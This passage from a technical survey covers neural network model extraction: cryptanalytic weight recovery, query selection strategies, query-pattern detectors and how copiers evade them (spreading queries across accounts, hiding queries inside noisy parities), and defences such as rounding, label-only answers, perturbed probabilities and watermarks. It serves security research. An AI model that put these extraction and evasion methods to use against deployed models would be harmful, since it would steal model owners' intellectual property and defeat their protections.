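where A holds the neuron's incoming weights, F is the linear map that the earlier layers compute near that input, and g is a constant that depends on the later layers. A copier who has recovered the earlier layers can calculate F and solve for A up to scale and sign.

Many first-layer neurons may be off at a given critical point, and the answers there give no information about the weights from those neurons. The copier therefore has to find several critical points of the same neuron and merge the partial results. Errors also build up, because a slightly wrong first layer makes F wrong when the copier recovers the second layer.

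### Exact recovery in 2025 and 2026

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks of this kind could hardly get past the third hidden layer in practice. A 2024 attack on eight layers of 256 neurons assumed that the copier already knew the size of every weight and needed only the signs. Liu and colleagues found that in deeper layers the equations often don't determine the weights, and that neurons from later layers can be mistaken for neurons in the layer under attack. After fixing both problems, they recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The relative error was at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space.

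Later attacks need less output from the target or less prior knowledge of it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, recovered networks with PReLU, a version of ReLU with an adjustable slope for negative inputs, even when the target returned only its top few probabilities. In the attack by Shen and colleagues, the copier doesn't need to know the number or width of the layers. They guess a layer's width, starting at one neuron and counting upwards. If the guess is three neurons too many, the weight vectors they recover for the next layer end in exactly three zeros.

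Hard labels make the search harder because the copier cannot measure slopes. The usual method starts from two inputs with different labels and bisects the line between them to find a point on the boundary between classes, as in the cut-off example. The copier then follows the boundary, and where it bends, a hidden neuron has usually switched.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used this approach on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Their copies agreed with the targets on over 98% of 100,000 random Gaussian inputs, but they don't report agreement on real images for these copies. An earlier method used adaptive queries to find each neuron's sign, taking further walks along the boundary. Ito and colleagues instead calculate the sign from points they have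 already collected, and about 50 points per neuron were usually enough. Finding those points still requires adaptive queries.

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined the same kind of search with training on hard labels in *Extraction meets Distillation*. Their search had access to the target's gradients, hidden activations and some of its true weights, which a real copier would not have. Even so, their copies of two CIFAR-10 networks agreed with the targets on only 56% and 58% of inputs. The copies did better than ordinary distillation on three measures.

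*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that exact attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and relatively small or simple ReLU networks, so they can't be applied to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks it studies. Goldfeder and colleagues' committee worked with 32-bit networks, but its errors were larger than those of the best exact attack.

### Choosing which images to send

Someone copying only a network's behaviour usually has a pool of images and a limited number of queries. *Knockoff Nets*, by Orekondy and colleagues, reports that choosing queries adaptively improved efficiency "in certain settings". Only about 6,000 of the 2.2 million images in its merged pool came from the training set of the bird classifier being copied, so 60,000 random draws would include about 160 of them, while an adaptive copier can find many more.

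The possible gain was probably modest, though. Substitutes built by querying random images from the merged pool were two to six percentage points less accurate than those built by querying the target's own training images. Finding all the relevant images in the pool might have raised accuracy by about that much.

*A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, an early version of the method known as ActiveThief, makes a more direct comparison. The researchers queried the target network with a random batch from a pool of 100,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a substitute on the hard labels it returned. They then ran the substitute on the rest of the pool, which takes no queries to the target, and used its predictions to choose the next batch. They repeated this for ten rounds.

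The study tried four ways of choosing the next batch:

- Uncertainty: images for which the substitute's probabilities are most evenly spread.
- K-center: images whose predicted probabilities are farthest from those of the images already queried.
- Adversarial: images whose predicted label changes after the smallest alteration, which lie near the substitute's boundary between classes.
- Combined: K-center selection from a shortlist of adversarial images.

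The table compares the combined strategy with random selection, using agreement with the target on its real test images.

| Target's task | Random, 10,000 queries | Combined, 10,000 | Random, 30,000 | Combined, 30,000 | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 91.64% | 95.40% | 97.36% | 98.18% | 98.81% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62.36% | 73.51% | 71.57% | 83.38% | 84.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.75% | 61.52% | 76.82% | 78.36% | 81.57% |
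| German traffic signs | 67.72% | 70.79% | 83.84% | 86.71% | 91.42% |

Choosing queries adaptively produced a large gain only on Fashion-MNIST, where 10,000 adaptive queries beat 30,000 random ones. On the other three tasks, the combined strategy gained 0.8 to 2.9 points over random selection with 30,000 queries, and on CIFAR-10 it did worse than random selection with 10,000. Differences of a point or two may be chance, since the combined strategy's agreement on Fashion-MNIST fell from 83.24% to 80.83% when the budget rose from 20,000 to 25,000 queries.

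With 10,000 queries, soft labels helped more than adaptive selection on two of the four tasks. On CIFAR-10, soft labels raised the best adaptive strategy's agreement from 64.20% to 77.29%. With hard labels, that strategy beat random selection by less than half a point. On traffic signs, soft labels added 14 points and adaptive selection added 5. Adaptive selection helped more on the other two tasks, adding 4.2 points on MNIST and 11.2 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 2.8 and 8.6 for soft labels.

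In Oliynyk and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, choosing synthetic images adaptively raised fidelity by a few points. Using a fixed set of real photographs of the same classes instead of synthetic images raised it by about 11 points in one test. This fits Shafran and colleagues' finding that data from the target's own distribution matters more than how the copier chooses queries.

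## Can a model's owner limit what a fixed query set reveals?

A model's owner can refuse suspicious queries, make the answers less informative, or mark the model so that copies can be recognised later. Researchers have mostly tested these defences against adaptive copiers, whose queries tend to look unusual and whose exact attacks need answers accurate to many digits. A copier who sends one batch of ordinary photographs is harder to detect.

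### Watching the queries

*PRADA*, which described the adaptive copying loop, also introduced an early detector for it. The detector measures how far apart the queries are for each customer separately.

1. For each new query, it finds the nearest earlier query that the target put in the same class and records the distance between them. For images, this is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.
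2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. It calculates how closely the remaining distances follow a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

The measure of fit is the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in increasing order, x̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ depend on what a bell curve would produce. A perfect fit gives W = 1. With only three distances, the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707, so distances of 9, 10 and 11 give W = 1, while 2, 2 and 11 give 0.75.

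The attacks known in 2018 made new inputs by shifting earlier ones by a fixed step, so many queries were nearly the same distance from their nearest neighbour. With a threshold of 0.96 on a digit classifier, the detector caught two such attacks after 120 and 130 queries. The first 100 queries in each were real digits, and the rest were altered ones. The detector caught a third attack, which started with 5,000 random inputs, at query 5,560. In all three cases, it raised the alarm only after the copier had finished sending a fixed set and begun to adapt.

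To measure false alarms, the researchers simulated honest customers who each sent 6,000 inputs. Some sent the same kind of images as the target's training data, some sent similar images from another collection, and others sent uniform random noise. None of them set off an alarm on the digit classifier. But a non-adaptive copier would send the same kinds of inputs, so a detector that raises no alarm for these customers can't catch that copier.

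Some fixed sets might still be detectable from the distances between queries. Beiser and colleagues' most successful set added copies of each digit with biased noise up to 1 on all 784 pixels. The length of such noise is about √(784/3) ≈ 16.2 and varies by only about 0.3, so nearly every copy lies about the same distance from its original. If the target puts both in the same class and no other query is closer, the distances will cluster around one value. *PRADA* reports a related effect, in which noisy versions of real images failed to disguise an attack because their distances formed a second peak.

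Other detectors check whether each input resembles the data that the target was built for. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) calls this futile against a copier who has data of that kind. The check would work better against a copier who sends unrelated photographs, but it would also flag honest customers who send unfamiliar images. Newer detectors are still tested mostly against artificial attacks. *FlowGuard* (2026) compares 200 queries from image-generating attacks with 200 real images, which count as legitimate, so its scores don't measure how well it detects an attack that uses real images.

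Copiers can also spread their queries over many accounts. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) found that *PRADA*'s detector failed completely against this tactic. Pooling the accounts made the attack visible again, until the copier mixed it into a much larger stream of ordinary queries. The detector then flagged nearly everything, so almost all of its alarms were false. Anthropic's report of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that large-scale copiers do spread their queries in practice. A copier can also avoid sending any queries by buying a log of other people's conversations.

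### A limit on every detector of this kind

A perfect detector, one that admitted only customers whose queries looked like random examples, would give the owner a mathematical guarantee that copying the model is no easier than learning it from random examples. Such learning is probably infeasible for some functions.

A theorem from 2023 shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, detectors can't guarantee in general that a model is safe from copying. It applies to every efficient defence that judges customers by the distribution of their queries. The targets it concerns can be computed by a decision tree of moderate size, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions about the input. If such a defence lets honest customers use the target freely, some copier can get past it and reconstruct the target.

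The assumption is that learning parity with noise is hard, even for methods with almost exponential running time. If every answer is correct, a copier can find the secret subset of bits that defines a parity by solving linear equations. If a random tenth of the answers are wrong, nobody knows a fast method, and the assumption implies that nobody can efficiently distinguish the noisy parities from coin flips without knowing the secret subset.

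A copier can use this to hide designed queries inside inputs that look random, using a secret they choose. The detector can't distinguish these inputs from an honest customer's, but the copier can use the secret to interpret the answers. The attack is non-adaptive, so it works even if the owner accepts only one batch of queries.

Neural networks can compute decision trees, so no such detector can protect every network. A detector may still stop careless copiers or protect particular networks. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that alter the answers. The theorem matters less for copying image classifiers, because ordinary photographs already look like legitimate queries.

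### Making the answers less informative

An owner who can't tell copiers from customers can give everyone less information. The table shows what a copier could work out about the earlier target's logits, (2, 1, 0), from different forms of answer. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

| Answer | What the customer reads | First logit minus second | First logit minus third |
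|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Rounded to one decimal | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Hard label | class 1 | above 0 | above 0 |

#### Rounding

Rounding the model's output probabilities is the defense that affects honest customers the least. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments on softmax models without hidden layers, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on copying. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only class labels.

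Rounding often removes more from the answers of modern image classifiers because they are so confident. Ullah and Khojasteh measured the total probability that a CIFAR-10 classifier gave to the nine classes below its top one, and the median across test images was 0.0000008. Rounding to five decimals would therefore turn the answers for at least half of the test images into a one and nine zeros, the same as a hard label. Someone copying only the model's behaviour probably loses little, because the full answers on those images were already close to hard labels.

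Weight recovery is more sensitive to rounding. Rounding to steps of size s adds a typical error of s/√12. When Martinelli and colleagues recovered a network with 256 hidden neurons, the typical remaining error was about 0.0015 per logit. Rounding the logits to two decimals would add an error of about 0.0029 per logit, nearly twice as much, while rounding to three decimals would add about 0.0003. Training on many answers might average out part of the rounding error, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much rounding would disrupt recovery from a fixed set.

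Exact attacks measure tiny differences between answers, so even very fine rounding can stop them. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja stopped an established attack with rounding that no customer would notice. They then adapted the attack and succeeded again, so the owner had to round more coarsely. Even that changed the average output by only about five parts in a million. But the main tests used networks with only 10 or 20 hidden neurons, and the paper tested the rounding against just one adapted attack. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) similarly found that rounding to four decimals ruined the recovery of weight directions in the feed-forward part of a transformer, but an adjusted method restored most of it.

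#### Returning only a label

Returning only hard labels takes much more away from honest customers. A clinic that sends uncertain scans to a specialist can't identify those scans from labels alone. Returning the top few probabilities is a compromise that lets the clinic identify them but hides the other probabilities.

Returning only labels instead of probabilities often has little effect on how closely a copy's behaviour matches the target's. *PRADA* compared copies trained on probabilities with copies trained on labels, using 5 to 50 real images per class. Probabilities raised agreement with the target by at most three percentage points. Probabilities mattered more for attacks that use the copy to find inputs that fool the target. With 50 digit images per class, 65% of such inputs fooled the target when the copy had learned from probabilities, and 48% when it had learned from labels. Shafran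 and colleagues' experiments with house numbers showed that having only labels is also a bigger handicap when the queries are unrelated to the task.

Hard labels are a much stronger defence against weight recovery from a fixed query set, because Expand-and-Cluster doesn't work with them. The attacks that recovered small networks from labels alone used adaptive queries.

#### Adding chosen errors

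An owner can also return some wrong answers on purpose. If the owner can't tell who is copying, these errors have to be rare, and *D-ADD* (2025) argues that changing answers for all users alike gives little protection, especially against hard-label copying.

Ullah and Khojasteh tried to place the errors where they would most harm the copier's substitute. They adapted a method for language models in which the owner uses a small network to stand in for that substitute. For each query and each class y, the owner estimates Δ(y), which measures how much worse the stand-in would become if it gave y slightly more probability. The service then adds λΔ(y) to the logit for y, where λ is the strength of the defence.

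At first, this hurt the target more than the copier. With λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-100, the substitute lost 5.9 points of accuracy and the target lost 12.2, because the changes pushed many close decisions to the wrong class. So Ullah and Khojasteh set λ separately for each query. If t is the top class and z are the logits, another class j overtakes t once λ exceeds

(z_t − z_j) / (Δ(j) − Δ(t))

for any class with Δ(j) > Δ(t). The owner keeps λ below the smallest of these values. Suppose the logits are (2, 1, 0) and Δ is (−1, 0, 3). The limits are 1/1 = 1 for the second class and 2/4 = 0.5 for the third. With λ = 0.4, the service returns probabilities of 0.451, 0.247 and 0.302, instead of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

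The target's accuracy stays the same, while substitutes trained on the altered probabilities lost 29.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.4 on CIFAR-100 and 13.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. Only customers who use just the top class are unaffected, although Ullah and Khojasteh report no loss to customers. In the example, a customer who reads the probabilities would wrongly think the third class more likely than the second.

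Because the defence leaves the top class unchanged, a copier who knows about it can discard the probabilities and train on the labels alone. They can do this after collecting the answers, without any new queries. Against such a copier, the defence protects the model's behaviour about as well as returning only labels would. It would also obstruct weight recovery from a fixed query set, since the altered probabilities come from a different function than the model's own.

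### Training the target to hide its weights

*Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) changes how the owner trains the target rather than altering its answers. It adds a penalty to the loss, λ Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖², summed over chosen pairs of neurons in a layer, which pushes the paired neurons towards similar weights. This is meant to make the two neurons switch on and off almost together, so that an attack that measures one bend in the output gets a mixture of both neurons' weights. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

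Wu, Liu and colleagues soon broke the defence (*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, November 2026). They adjusted an existing attack to allow for similar neurons and recovered the protected layer, up to scale and sign, in all six small MNIST networks they tested. The original attack had failed because of how it sorted its measurements, which were still good enough to identify each neuron.

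Both papers assume an adaptive copier. Similar neurons might cause more trouble for a copier with a fixed query set. Sandbrink and colleagues found that same-size substitutes had the most difficulty matching targets whose weight vectors were bunched together, and Expand-and-Cluster could merge two target neurons whose weights are nearly parallel.

### Marks that survive copying

An owner can watermark the target by secretly training it to give a surprising answer to certain inputs, such as images with a small white square in one corner. If a suspect model gives the same surprising answers, the owner has evidence that it came from the target.

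Ordinary watermarks often disappear when someone trains a substitute on normal queries. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, illustrate this with a target that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if they add up to more than 1. As a watermark, it also answers "yes" whenever x₂ = −1, a value that never occurs in normal use. The target computes the score below and answers "yes" if it is positive:

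max(0, x₁) + 2 max(0, x₂) − max(0, x₂ + 2) + 1

A substitute trained on normal inputs learned the score 0.96 max(0, x₁) + 1.08 max(0, x₂) − 1.

| Input | Target's score | Substitute's score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| (0.5, −1), watermark | 0.50 | −0.52 |

The substitute is almost right on normal inputs but lacks the watermark, because no query had a negative x₂. Copying a model with a fixed set of ordinary images would leave out a watermark in the same way, even if the copier didn't know it existed.

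Jia and colleagues' remedy is to make the target use the same neurons for the watermark as for its real task. They measure how thoroughly two groups of inputs mix inside the network with

E = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln( Σⱼ e^(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ e^(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖²/T) )

where hᵢ holds the hidden neurons' values for input i, j runs over the other inputs in the same group, k runs over all other inputs, and T sets how much small distances count. If the groups are far apart, each ratio is close to 1 and E is close to 0. If two groups of equal size mix completely, each ratio is about a half and E is about 0.69. During training, the owner raises E for a mixture of watermarked inputs and real inputs from the class that the watermark should trigger. A substitute that learns to recognise the class then tends to learn the watermark too.

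In the watermarking test, the copier knew the target's architecture and had its training images without the labels, the best fixed query set a copier could hope for. The copied models gave the owner's chosen answer on more than 38% of watermarked inputs on average, compared with less than 10% for ordinary watermarks. Watermarking lowered the target's accuracy by less than 0.81 percentage points on average.

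The owner doesn't need every watermark to survive. Suppose an independent model gives the chosen answer on 10% of watermarked inputs. It would have about a 4% chance of doing so on at least five out of 20, whereas a copy with a 38% rate would have a more than 90% chance. Jia and colleagues report that an owner can claim a model with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries.

Such a result supports a claim that the suspect model derives from the target. It can't show who did the copying, since the suspect's owner may have bought the model or the query set from someone else. It also doesn't help if the copier never lets outsiders query the copy. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for networks that process graphs, judges watermarks by whether the owner can still verify them on the copy, not by whether they reduce the copy's agreement with the target. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) points out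 that a copier may be able to remove a watermark after copying.

A copier who recovers the weights exactly also gets the watermark, because the copy gives the same answer as the target on every input. Removing the watermark would require further training.

Owners of language models can mark the replies so that a model trained on them carries a statistical trace. A copier with a saved log can try to remove the trace by rewriting the replies before training. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested two rewriting methods, one of which translated the replies into another language and back. Both weakened but did not remove the trace from one of the marking methods, and both made the substitute less faithful to the target. Translation damaged the substitute's abilities more than the other rewriting method did.
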